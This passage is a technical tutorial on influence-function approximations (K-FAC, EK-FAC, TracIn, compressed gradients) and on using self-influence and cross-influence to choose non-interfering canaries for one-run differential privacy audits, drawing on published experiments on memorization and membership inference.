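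All other directions contribute nothing to the score. In the example above, point A would score zero, since its gradient lies along a direction of low curvature. Leaving these directions out can help when the estimates for them are mostly noise. On the network with 3,000 parameters, Arnoldi with enough directions found mislabelled images better than the exact Hessian did, which Schioppa and colleagues attribute to curvatures close to zero. However, the method keeps strongly negative curvatures, because it selects the largest absolute values. Schioppa and colleagues had to discard these by hand for one fine-tuned model, which had ended up at a saddle point.

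Projecting onto ten directions also limits the choice of canaries, because at most ten points can then have positive self-influence and no cross-influence with one another. Ten directions may be enough to rank points by self-influence, but they make points look more dependent on one another than they are.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) was introduced in 2015 to speed up training. It keeps all directions in parameter space and simplifies the Gauss-Newton Hessian enough to make it easy to invert.

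A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 16 trillion entries. For a single example, the gradient for the weight between input i and output j is the product aᵢsⱼ, where aᵢ is the value of the input and sⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. The curvature entry for this weight and the weight between input k and output l is therefore the average of aᵢaₖsⱼsₗ over the data. K-FAC replaces this with the average of aᵢaₖ times the average of sⱼsₗ. This requires only two smaller matrices, one 1,000 by 1,000 and the other 4,000 by 4,000, with 17 million entries in total. Inverting these two matrices is enough to invert the approximation for the whole layer. K-FAC also ignores all curvature between different layers.

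The software computes the averages in one pass over the training data. It computes the slopes sⱼ using labels drawn at random from the model's predictions instead of the true labels, because this gives the Gauss-Newton Hessian for the usual classification loss. Each inverse-Hessian-vector product then takes only a few matrix multiplications per layer.

K-FAC can be far off because it replaces an average of products with a product of averages. If a layer has a single weight, and half the examples have a² = 4 and s² = 0.1 while the other half have a² = 0.1 and s² = 4, the true curvature is 0.4, but K-FAC gives 2.05 × 2.05 = 4.2. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and measures the curvature along each of them in another pass over the data, which gives the correct 0.4 here. The directions themselves can still be wrong. Convolutional layers need further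 assumptions because they apply the same weights at many places in an image, so their gradients are sums of such products.

EK-FAC uses a lot of memory. For the layer above, it stores the two tables of directions and 4 million curvatures. Together these are 21 million numbers, more than five times the number of weights. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by splitting the tables across several GPUs.

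Whether the correction is worth the extra pass depends on the use. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence scores pick out those sentences. The K-FAC and EK-FAC scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97, and the right sentences made up 56.1% of the top ten with EK-FAC and 55.9% with K-FAC. How they stored the gradients mattered much more. When they shrank the gradients by keeping only the 32 strongest components of each layer's table, instead of projecting them at random, the rank correlation with their other versions dropped to between 0.20 and 0.75. They tested this on only 16 pairs of sentences for each pattern, so the exact numbers may not mean much.

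### Scores from gradients alone

The simplest way to deal with the Hessian is to leave it out. Cross-influence then becomes the dot product of two points' gradients, and self-influence becomes the squared length of a single point's gradient. These scores rank points in the same order as very strong damping does.

TracIn, a method from 2020, has a better justification for doing this. When training takes a step of size η on the example z′, the parameters move by −η∇ℓ(z′), and the loss on z falls by about η∇ℓ(z)ᵀ∇ℓ(z′). The sum of these reductions over all the steps that used z′ estimates how much z′ contributed to the model's performance on z. Storing the parameters at every step is impractical, so TracIn adds up the dot products at a few saved checkpoints. It can't be used on a model published without checkpoints.

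Schioppa and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 20% of the MNIST images, trained on the result and ranked the images by self-influence. Average precision is 100 if every mislabelled image ranks above every other image:

| Method | Scoring time in seconds | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 4,900 | 95.0 |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 1.9 | 92.9 |
| Gradients at 100 random directions | 1.9 | 93.9 |
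| TracIn, final checkpoint only | 5 | 94.0 |
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 42 | 98.7 |

The Arnoldi time excludes the initial 353 seconds. Curvature information made no difference here, while the earlier checkpoints helped a lot. A likely reason is that the gradient on a memorized label is close to zero in the final model, as in linear regression, but still large at the earlier checkpoints.

Curvature did help on a translation model. Schioppa and colleagues looked for sentences paired with the wrong translation, and Arnoldi with ten directions reached an average precision of 47.8, compared to 31.3 for random directions. Gradient length is a reasonable baseline for self-influence, but it may do worse than a curvature-based score on a new task.

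### Compressed gradients

For a model with 100 million parameters, a single gradient takes 400 megabytes, which is too much to store for every training point. A random projection shortens the gradient to a few thousand numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of the original entries. Dot products between gradients stay approximately the same on average. TRAK (2023) popularized random projection for data attribution, and TrackStar adapted it to the training data of large language models.

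TrackStar also includes a rough correction for curvature. It averages the products ĝĝᵀ over the training set, where ĝ is a compressed gradient, mixes in the same average over the queries, and uses the result R in place of the Hessian. R is small enough to invert easily. But its gradients are computed from the true labels, so, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, R approximates the Hessian only loosely. If R comes from the training gradients alone, then ĝᵀR⁻¹ĝ is n times the leverage that the gradient would have as an input in a linear regression. A training point whose gradient is not a linear combination of the others therefore gets the maximum score, n, regardless of the gradient's length.

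The compression adds noise that matters more for cross-influence than for self-influence. After compression to k numbers, two perpendicular gradients typically have a cosine of about ±1/√k, which is about ±0.03 for k = 1,000. This error is harmless when searching for near-duplicates, but it limits how well we can confirm that two canaries are independent.

### Scores normalized to unit length

TrackStar and many other pipelines divide each vector by its length before taking dot products. The normalized score of two points is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors a(z) and a(z′) from the previous section:

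I(z, z′) / √(I(z, z) · I(z′, z′))

For a single point this is I(z, z)/I(z, z) = 1. Every point with a nonzero gradient, including both the ordinary dog photograph and the cat labelled "chair", therefore has a self-influence of exactly 1, so these scores cannot rank points by memorability.

Normalizing is useful for explaining a model's output because, without it, a few training examples with huge gradients rank at the top for almost every query. However, when Sindlinger and colleagues searched Wikipedia for the sources of facts, 22% of the top results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They blame normalization, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text.

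The normalized score is still useful for selecting canaries because it measures how similar two points are. In the one-parameter example, the score for the numbers 0 and 9 is −1 because they pull the parameter in opposite directions. An auditor who also needs the vectors' lengths can save them before normalizing.

### What a selection costs

Dagréou and colleagues begin by computing the self-influence of every training image, which for CIFAR-10 requires 50,000 inverse-Hessian-vector products. If LiSSA took 1,000 steps per score and used one image per step, it would need 50 million Hessian-vector products. Training their network takes 20 passes over the data, or a million image gradients, so the scores would take at least fifty times as much computation as the training. K-FAC needs a pass or two over the data to fit its approximation, then one gradient and some matrix multiplications per image.

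Dagréou and colleagues keep the 10,000 images with the highest self-influence as candidates and compute the influence of each candidate on each of the others. The resulting table has 100 million entries, half of them redundant because it is symmetric, and takes up 400 megabytes. A table for all 50,000 images would have 2.5 billion entries. The gradients need far more space because the network, a small image classifier called WRN-16-4, has about 2.7 million parameters. The 10,000 preconditioned gradients (gradients already multiplied by H⁻¹) fill about 108 gigabytes, which exceeds the 80 gigabytes of a large A100 GPU, so they must be processed in blocks or compressed. The dot products take a GPU only minutes. Selecting 1,000 canaries and then optimizing them took 1.2 hours on one A100.

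### Software in 2026

Dagréou and colleagues computed their scores with Kronfluence, a library for K-FAC and EK-FAC. The main newer alternative is Bergson, which Quirke and colleagues develop at the research group EleutherAI. Sindlinger and colleagues used it for their experiments. Bergson offers K-FAC, EK-FAC, TRAK and TrackStar, and can save gradients to disk. In its developers' own comparison on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, both libraries could run EK-FAC on models of up to 14 billion parameters. For plain gradient dot products, the limits were 72 billion parameters for Bergson and 32 billion for Kronfluence.

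Neither library includes conjugate gradient, LiSSA or Arnoldi. A third library, dattri, includes all three as well as TracIn, but its limit for EK-FAC in the same comparison was 0.77 billion parameters. Of the older solvers, the Kronecker-factored ones have held up best. Sindlinger and colleagues found K-FAC more consistent than the other two methods they tested, TrackStar and gradient similarity. Bergson's built-in TrackStar pipeline normalizes gradients to unit length, which gives every point the same self-influence, so ranking points by self-influence requires a different configuration.

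## Ranking points by self-influence

An auditor who ranks training points by self-influence wants the memorized points at the top. Checking such a ranking requires a measure of memorization that doesn't depend on gradients or the Hessian. Feldman and Zhang (2020) obtained one in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by training thousands of networks on different subsets of the same dataset.

### The memorization score

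The memorization score of a training point z is the probability that the model labels z correctly after training on it, minus the probability that it does so after training without it:

mem(z) = P(correct on z, trained on D) − P(correct on z, trained on D without z)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. An ordinary photograph of a dog scores about 0, and a photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores close to 1.

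Measuring the scores of 50,000 images one at a time, to within a standard deviation of 0.1, would take about 5 million trainings. Feldman and Zhang avoid this by training each model on a random 70% of the data, which leaves out many images at once. Each model is a "with" model for the images it trained on and a "without" model for the rest. An image's estimated score is the share of "with" models that label it correctly minus the share of "without" models that do.

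With 4,000 models, for example, each image is in the training data of about 2,800 and missing from about 1,200. If 99% of the models trained on an image and 20% of the others label it correctly, its score is 0.79, with a standard error of roughly 0.01. The same models can also be used to compute the scores of all the other images.

This estimate differs slightly from the definition because each model is trained without 30% of the data. If an image has one near-copy in the training set, its exact score is about 0, since the model can learn the label from the copy. But 30% of the models trained without the image are also trained without the copy, so the estimate is about 0.3.

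Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. About 32% of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images score at least 0.3, and 18,099 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, score above 0.25. The models memorize much less of MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. Images that score near 0 look typical of their class. Those near 1 are a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled images, though Feldman and Zhang judged this by eye and did not count each kind.

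They explain the mixture with a theory that Feldman proposed a year earlier. Natural datasets contain many rare kinds of image, some with only one example in the training set. To do well on similar images later, a model has to memorize that one example. It cannot distinguish a useful rare example from a labelling error, so it memorizes both.

The scores depend little on the network. On CIFAR-100, four architectures gave similar sets of memorized images, especially when their accuracies were close. An auditor could therefore plausibly use one network's scores to choose canaries for another. Feldman and Zhang have published their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

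### Self-influence as a cheap substitute

Few people can afford thousands of training runs for a new dataset. Self-influence estimates a similar quantity using only one trained model, but with three differences.

The memorization score counts correct answers, while self-influence measures loss. Suppose removing an image from the training set lowers the probability of its label from 90% to 60%. The loss on that image rises by 0.4, but the model still gives the right answer, so the memorization score doesn't change. If an image is mislabeled and the probability of its given label falls from 1% to 0.01%, the loss rises by 4.6, and again the model's answer stays the same.

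*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) uses a version between the two. It estimates the change in the probability q of the correct label instead of the change in the loss. Because the loss is −ln q, a small change in q equals −q times the change in the loss. The score is therefore the ordinary self-influence multiplied by q, which greatly lowers the scores of points that the model gets badly wrong.

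The memorization score is also an average over many trained models, while self-influence describes a single one. Zheng and Jiang found that models trained from different random seeds ranked the training examples similarly, and they used only one model for the rest of their work. Their datasets were small, and they trained only the last few layers of each model. Networks trained from scratch can differ more between runs.

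Finally, self-influence estimates the effect of removing a point by extrapolating from a small change in its weight, while the memorization score uses models trained without the point. *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization* (Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli, 2023) treats removal as lowering the point's weight by 1/n and keeps all the higher-order terms that the usual formula drops. The usual formula gives the effect of removal only if those terms are negligible, and they were not for point C in the regression example.

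### Why the last layer is not enough

Both measures would take much less compute if they needed only the network's last layer. Feldman and Zhang tried this on CIFAR-100. They trained one network on all the images, kept the features it computed just before the last layer, and retrained only that layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared to 18,099 with full retraining.

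The shortcut fails because the "without" models use features from a network that trained on the image and learned to place it near other images of its class. A new last layer can then label the image correctly without training on it. The test accuracies fit this explanation. The retrained last layers reached 75.8%, about the same as the network trained on all the data, while full networks trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3%.

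Schioppa and colleagues saw a similar loss with influence functions. When they searched for wrong translations using only the last three layers of the decoder, the part of the model that generates the translation, Arnoldi's average precision fell from 47.8 to 28.1. But for a large image model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, using the top 10% of the parameters did better than using all of them, 64.4 against 57.0. According to Kounavis and colleagues, the last part of a network is enough if the largest eigenvalues of the inverse Hessian belong to it. This is difficult to check in a large network because those eigenvalues correspond to the directions of lowest curvature, which are the hardest to measure.

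### Wrong labels and unusual inputs

A high self-influence can mean that a point has the wrong label, that its input is unusual, or both. This is easiest to see in a logistic regression with two classes. If the model gives probability q to the label of a point with features x, the gradient of the loss is x multiplied by 1 − q, up to sign. The self-influence is therefore

I(z, z) = (1 − q)² · xᵀH⁻¹x

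The first factor is the squared prediction error. The second depends only on the features and is large if few other training points resemble x.

Consider three photographs in a dataset of cats and chairs, with made-up numbers:

| Photograph | q | (1 − q)² | xᵀH⁻¹x | Self-influence | Self-influence times q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat, labelled "cat" | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
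| Ordinary cat, labelled "chair" | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| Hairless cat in a jumper, labelled "cat" | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.038 |

The mislabelled cat and the hairless cat have exactly the same self-influence, so we can't tell from the score alone which label is wrong. The hairless cat scores three times as high as the mislabelled one on Zheng and Jiang's version, shown in the last column. For fixed features and a fixed Hessian, their score is largest at q = ⅓ and falls to zero as q approaches 0, while ordinary, loss-based self-influence keeps rising. The loss-based version is probably better for finding labelling errors.

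The same split holds for each fully connected layer of a deep network if we approximate the curvature with K-FAC. The layer's contribution to self-influence is the product of two numbers, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. At the last layer, that gradient is the model's predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label.

Real datasets contain both kinds of high-scoring point. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) used TRAK to measure self-influence on a dataset of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A network trained in the standard way learns to rely on the background, so it has to memorize the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. These exceptions had higher self-influence than the majority. They are correctly labeled photographs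 of ordinary birds, but they are unusual because the shortcut the model learned fails on them. Training with a method designed to discourage such shortcuts largely removed the difference in self-influence. A point's self-influence therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as on the data.

Zheng and Jiang measured how unusual the highest-scoring examples are in a set of 6,920 film-review sentences, in which annotators had marked every phrase as positive or negative. On average, 23% of the phrases in a negative sentence are positive. The share is 36% in the negative sentences with the highest 10% of scores and 15% in those with the lowest 10%. Positive sentences show the reverse pattern, with 74% positive phrases in the highest-scoring group and 95% in the lowest. One negative sentence with a score of zero reads, in full, "A mess", while one of the highest-scoring describes a film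 as "a monumental achievement in practically every facet of inept filmmaking".

The results were similar on a task where the model must decide whether one sentence implies another. One of the examples with the highest self-influence requires the model to infer that a man playing a keyboard is playing the piano, and "keyboard" and "piano" appear as a pair only twice in the training data.

### Removing one end of the ranking

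Several groups have tested self-influence scores by removing the highest- or lowest-scoring points and retraining. Removing the highest-scoring points should help the model if most of them are errors and hurt it if most are rare but correct.

On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found that removing the 32% of images with memorization scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for the same number of random images. Zheng and Jiang ran the same kind of test with self-influence, averaging over five retrainings. On the film reviews, removing the 30% of examples with the highest self-influence lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. They saw the same pattern on their two other language datasets and on a sample of 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

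Zheng and Jiang take the CIFAR-10 result as verification that self-influence works like the memorization score, because Feldman and Zhang had seen the same effect. This is fairly weak evidence, since two rankings can both put useful images at the top but choose different images. Comparing the two scores image by image would be a much better test.

Schioppa and colleagues ranked the ImageNet images by self-influence, removed equal shares from either the top or the bottom, and retrained ResNet-50. Removing the low scorers hurt accuracy more. Feldman and Zhang had found that random removal hurts accuracy less, and they explained this by saying that most images are easy and contribute nothing. If so, removing the easiest images, which score lowest, should hurt accuracy least, and that is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-50 result.

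A possible answer is that easy images are replaceable individually but not as a group. A model can do without any single ordinary photograph of a strawberry because hundreds of others remain. If all the ordinary ones are removed, it must learn what strawberries look like from cluttered and oddly shaped examples. Random removal doesn't have this effect because it removes every kind of image equally. Schioppa and colleagues did not include random removal, so their experiment can't settle the question. The two research groups also ranked the images by different scores.

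In very noisy data, the top scorers are mostly errors and removing them helps a great deal. Schioppa and colleagues scored 100 million German-English sentence pairs collected from the web, many of them not translations at all, and trained new translation models on the pairs with the lowest self-influence. They measured quality with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100:

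| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 17.8 |
| 14% kept by simple rules | 22.6 |
| Lowest 10% by self-influence | 30.8 |
| Lowest 5% | 30.3 |
| Lowest 1% | 19.6 |

The lowest 1% did badly because its pairs, such as "Statistik Schweiz" and "Statistics Switzerland", are clean but very short, so the model learns almost nothing from them.

All of these experiments measure how useful the points are for accuracy on other data, but that doesn't matter to a privacy auditor. A labelling error and a rare bird can be equally good canaries, as long as the model's loss on each depends strongly on whether it was in the training set.

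### Models that fit every label

As in regression, the self-influence of a point falls to zero once the model fits its label completely, even if the label is wrong. A model that trains for long enough fits every label, which can ruin the ranking.

Schioppa and colleagues encountered this when they extended their MNIST experiment, in which 20% of the images have random wrong labels. They trained the same network for 100 passes over the data instead of 10, once without a penalty on large parameters and once with one. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 20.

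| Method | 10 passes | 100 passes | 100 passes with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 95.0 | 43.6 | 87.3 |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 92.9 | 42.3 | 80.2 |
| TracIn, final checkpoint only | 94.0 | 39.9 | 97.9 |
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 98.7 | 72.1 | 99.0 |

Without the penalty, longer training ruined the ranking for every method that uses only the final model. TracIn with ten checkpoints did better, probably because it also uses gradients from earlier in training. The penalty helped because it kept the network from overfitting.

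The derivation of the influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but in this experiment the network trained for ten times as long gave much worse rankings. Anyone ranking points by self-influence should first check how well the model fits its training data. If nearly all the losses are close to zero, an earlier checkpoint or a model trained with a stronger penalty will probably rank the points better.

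Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, used the collapse of the scores to guess which images a model was trained on. They found that the self-influence formula gives values tightly clustered around zero for training images, but can give very large values for other images. In their attack, an image is classified as a training image if its value falls within a narrow interval and the model labels it correctly.

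For an image outside the training set, the self-influence formula mostly reflects the model's larger error on images it hasn't seen, rather than a leave-one-out effect. A low value therefore suggests that an image was in the training data, even though a high value suggests that an image is worth choosing as a canary.

They tested the attack on image classifiers trained on between 100 and 25,000 images. The numbers are balanced accuracies, the average of the success rates on members and on non-members, where guessing gives 0.5. For 25,000 training images, the results were:

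| Dataset | Self-influence | Attack using only the model's outputs | Guess "member" if the label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 0.616 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.949 | 0.927 | 0.762 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.964 | 0.978 | 0.877 |

With 100 training images, the self-influence attack reached 0.99 on CIFAR-10. It beat the other attacks at most of the training-set sizes tested, but at 25,000 images it beat the output-based attack only on CIFAR-100. It also takes about 0.7 seconds per image, while the output-based attack takes a fraction of a millisecond and doesn't need access to the model's parameters.

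The balanced accuracy alone does not show the attack's high false positive rate, which is a bigger problem for auditors. On CIFAR-10 with 25,000 training images, the attack recognized every member but also misclassified 45% of non-members as members. An audit that allows a 5% false positive rate could not use the attack in this form.

The attack gets weaker if training uses random crops and mirror images, as most image training does. The original photograph may then never be used in training, and the scores of the training images spread out. Cohen and Giryes recovered most of the attack's lost strength by averaging the gradient over several altered versions of each image. An auditor who computes self-influence for a model trained this way has the same problem and could use the same fix.

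### Choosing canaries by TracIn score

*Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (Hartley and Tsaftaris, 2022) tested whether self-influence predicts which images make good canaries. Hartley and Tsaftaris were interested in private details, such as a patient's name left on an X-ray. For each dataset and network, they ranked the training images by TracIn self-influence over ten checkpoints and took the 15 highest and the 15 lowest. For each of these 30 images, they trained a new model on the dataset with a small letter "A" drawn in the corner of that image alone.

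To test whether a model had memorized the letter, they added it to images from a different dataset, measured how much the model's output changed, and subtracted the average change caused by random patches of the same size. A positive result means the model is more sensitive to the letter than to a random patch.

On MNIST, the correlation between this measure and self-influence was 0.43 for a simple network. That is weak, especially since taking only the two extremes of a ranking tends to inflate a correlation. There was no significant correlation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, or on CIFAR-10. Many of the images with the lowest self-influence led the model to memorize the letter.

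Hartley and Tsaftaris suggest two reasons. On harder datasets, the letter may be easier for the network to learn than the image's features, regardless of which image contains the letter. TracIn may also fail to find the memorable examples when images are more complex.

Another, simpler explanation is that they ranked the images before adding the letter, so the scores describe the original images and not the canaries. Adding a unique mark changes an image's features and therefore its gradient. An ordinary image with a low score may become easy for the model to memorize once it has a letter in the corner that no other image has. Their result is a poor guide to how well self-influence works for canaries that the auditor leaves unchanged. It does suggest that auditors should recompute the scores if they alter the canaries after selecting them.

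### A measure that disagrees

The studies so far treat a point as memorized if the network depends on it to predict its label correctly. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, use a different definition. They give every training image a second, random label and attach an extra output layer to predict it from the network's features. This layer doesn't affect how the rest of the network trains. Because the labels are random, the layer can learn them only if the features contain enough detail to tell individual images apart. When the network was trained on ImageNet's normal labels, the layer learned about 70% of the random ones.

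They averaged the random-label accuracy on each CIFAR-100 image over 50 training runs and found a correlation of only 0.08 with the image's memorization score. Noise can't explain this, because repeated estimates of the random-label accuracy correlated with each other at about 0.9. The distributions also differ in shape, with most memorization scores near one of two peaks and the random-label accuracies in a single bell curve.

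Becker and colleagues argue that the memorization score measures generalization, since it tests whether a model can label an image correctly after learning only from the others. On this view, the score measures how unusual an image is within its dataset. An ordinary dog photograph scores 0, even though the network's features may contain plenty of detail about that particular photograph.

That is a fair criticism of the name, but it matters less for an audit that uses the loss, because detail in the features doesn't help if the loss on the canary stays the same. Another of their experiments supports this. They trained an ImageNet model with a penalty that makes the random labels harder to predict, then tried to guess which images were in the training data. The penalty lowered the accuracy of the guesses only from 64.3% to 62.3%. For choosing canaries, the memorization score is the better standard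 for judging self-influence.

Their argument does expose one weakness that affects auditors. As with the two copies of point C in the regression example, two images that resemble only each other both get a low memorization score and a low self-influence, even if the network has memorized them. An auditor can't use either score to distinguish them from ordinary photographs.

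## Using cross-influence to measure how much points overlap

A point with high self-influence is still a poor canary if another canary closely resembles it. Cross-influence measures this overlap.

### What the sign means

Two photographs can have a positive, zero or negative cross-influence:

- Positive: two shots of the same red car from almost the same angle, both labelled "automobile". Training on either one helps the model with the other, so removing one raises the loss on the other.
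- Zero, or close to it: a cat labelled "chair" and an aerial view of a ship labelled "ship". The model relies on different features for each, so removing one hardly changes the loss on the other.
- Negative: two similar photographs of cats, one labelled "cat" and the other "chair". Each pulls the model away from the other's label, so removing one lowers the loss on the other.

In a logistic regression with two classes, the sign comes from the labels and the features:

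I(z, z′) = ±(1 − q)(1 − q′) · xᵀH⁻¹x′

The sign is plus if the labels agree and minus if they differ, and q and q′ are the probabilities the model gives to the two labels. In the earlier example of cats and chairs, xᵀH⁻¹x was 0.1 for an ordinary cat. Suppose xᵀH⁻¹x′ is 0.09 for two different ordinary cats. If both are labelled "chair" and q = q′ = 0.2, their cross-influence is 0.058, nearly as high as their self-influence of 0.064. If one is labelled "cat" with q = 0.99 and the other is labelled "chair" with q′ = 0.2, their cross-influence is only −0.0007. But the self-influence of the correctly labelled cat is 0.00001, so its loss depends about 70 times as much on the mislabelled cat as on its own photograph. A cross-influence is therefore hard to interpret without the self-influence of the point whose loss changes.

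Dagréou and colleagues associate interference with positive cross-influence. A negative value of the same size changes the loss by the same amount in the opposite direction, so an auditor has reason to avoid both.

Removing a training point usually changes the model's prediction on that point more than on any other. In *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) searched for the input at which a model's predictions reveal most about whether a given image was in the training data. They modelled the networks as Gaussian processes to avoid retraining, and in their image experiments the best input was the image itself. For networks trained in the usual way, it was either the image or a slightly altered version of it, in effect a near-duplicate.

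### Why near-duplicates hide each other

Near-identical photographs mask each other's influence, as the two copies of point C do in the regression example, because the model can learn the label of both from either one. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of many circles and few stars. A model retrained without two of the circles still classifies those two correctly, but a model retrained without one of the stars misclassifies that star.

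Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how misleading self-influence can be in this situation. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on questions and answers. The dataset had 1,000 unique records and another 100 records in five versions each: the original and four near-duplicates, each with one random word or word fragment of the answer replaced. Like Feldman and Zhang, they measured influence by training on random subsets. They trained 1,000 models, each on about half of the 1,500 records, and computed the influence of every record on the loss of every record, 2.25 million values in all, without using the Hessian.

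They also tested how much of the text someone could extract. They gave a model trained on all the records each question and compared its answer with the true one using BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were:

| Records | Self-influence | BLEU | Largest influence divided by second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 | 9.1 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 | 1.3 |

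The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence, but the model reproduced them five times as well. For example, when asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" comes from, the model correctly answered that a fish wholesaler had wanted a name that would appeal to the American market, and it listed the two names he had rejected. It got the wholesaler's name and the date wrong.

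If a single version had been enough for the model to learn the record completely, the fifth version would make a difference only in models trained without the other four. Each of those four is left out with probability ½, so all four are missing from only one model in 16. The self-influence would then be about 1.41/16, or 0.09, which is much lower than 0.495. Seeing more versions must therefore have kept lowering the loss. A leave-one-out score would probably be lower than 0.495, because it always leaves the other four versions in the training data.

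Self-influence measures how much the model depends on one exact record. Someone whose medical history appears on five websites probably cares more about whether the model can repeat it, and self-influence can be a badly misleading measure of that.

The last column of the table gives the ratio of the largest influence from any training record to the next largest, which Meeus and colleagues call the top-1 influence margin. The training record with the most influence on a given record is usually that record itself, so a margin close to 1 means some other record matters almost as much. The margin separated the two groups more clearly than self-influence did.

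They then looked for natural near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, using 1,000 image classifiers and 20,000 of its images. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the smallest margin had a self-influence of 0.6680, while another image had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The two photographs are visibly near-duplicates, as are the pairs with the next five smallest margins.

Meeus and colleagues examined only these six, so we don't know how many near-duplicates the method misses. Restricting the search to images with above-median self-influence is sensible, because the ratio of two influences close to zero is mostly noise. But an image with many near-duplicates may have below-median self-influence, in which case the search skips it. An auditor using Hessian-based scores could instead look for cosines close to 1, since near-duplicates with the same label have almost the same gradient.

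### How canaries interfere in a one-run audit

Suppose two of the canaries in a one-run audit are almost identical cats labelled "chair". The model gives "chair" a probability of 1% for both if it trained on neither, 80% if it trained on one, and 95% if it trained on both. The auditor can therefore tell how many of the two the model trained on. But half the time it trained on exactly one, and the auditor has to guess which. On average, 75% of the guesses about the two are right. If only one of the cats were a canary, the auditor would guess right every time.

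Less similar canaries also add noise to each other's scores. If the canaries' effects add up, each other canary j contributes a variance of I(zᵢ, zⱼ)²/4 to the score of canary i, because a fair coin flip, which has a variance of ¼, determines whether j is included. Suppose that including a canary raises its own score by 1. One near-duplicate with a cross-influence of 0.9 then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.45, while 999 weakly related canaries with cross-influences of ±0.03 together add noise with a standard deviation of 0.47.

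If this noise is roughly normal and the canaries are otherwise alike, an auditor who allows 5% false positives catches 68% of the included canaries, compared with 100% without interference. With cross-influences of ±0.1, the share falls to 16%. The mixed signs matter because if every canary raised all the other scores by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

As Dagréou and colleagues point out, the ordinary training data are part of every run, so they may shift a canary's score but don't add this kind of run-to-run noise. They can still make a canary worse, because a near-duplicate in the ordinary data lowers the canary's self-influence, and shifts that differ between canaries make their scores harder to compare in a single ranking.

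### What theory says about the limits of one run

Differential privacy protects each person even from an attacker who knows everyone else's data. The auditor in a one-run audit doesn't know the other coin flips and is therefore weaker than that attacker. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that this is one of exactly three reasons why the best possible one-run audit can fall short of the true ε. They illustrate each with an algorithm that has no privacy at all, so a perfect audit would get every guess right:

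- One algorithm publishes a single randomly chosen record. The auditor learns nothing about the other canaries and must guess blindly on almost all of them.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with probability p and otherwise nothing. The best achievable accuracy is ½ + p/2, or 50.5% if p is 1%.
- The third takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd. Someone who knows all the entries but one can work out the last. An auditor who knows none of them is right half the time.

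Only the third is a case of interference. Choosing canaries carefully can reduce interference and avoid canaries that the algorithm barely exposes, but it can't help if revealing outputs are rare.

The proof uses a quantity that measures how strongly the output o points to canary i:

ℓᵢ(o) = ln [P(o | canary i in) / P(o | canary i out)]

The probabilities average over the coin flips of all the other canaries. The best guess about canary i is right with probability e^|ℓᵢ|/(e^|ℓᵢ| + 1), so an auditor who makes k guesses should choose the k canaries with the largest |ℓᵢ|. Differential privacy limits the same ratio to e^ε when the other coin flips are fixed, and averaging over them can only bring the ratio closer to 1. Keinan and colleagues prove that a one-run audit approaches the true ε if and only if the number of canaries with |ℓᵢ| close to ε grows without limit as the auditor adds canaries.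 This condition always holds for algorithms that process each record separately.

*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* reaches a similar conclusion using information theory. It treats each coin flip as a bit that the auditor tries to receive through a noisy channel. A guess carries at most as much information about its own canary's coin as it would for someone who knew all the other coins, and the privacy guarantee limits this second amount. The two amounts can be equal only if the guess does not depend on the other coins, so interference always keeps the error rate above the lowest rate that the guarantee allows. The paper concludes that auditors should always avoid interference, and that n canaries need at least n independent sources of noise in the algorithm.

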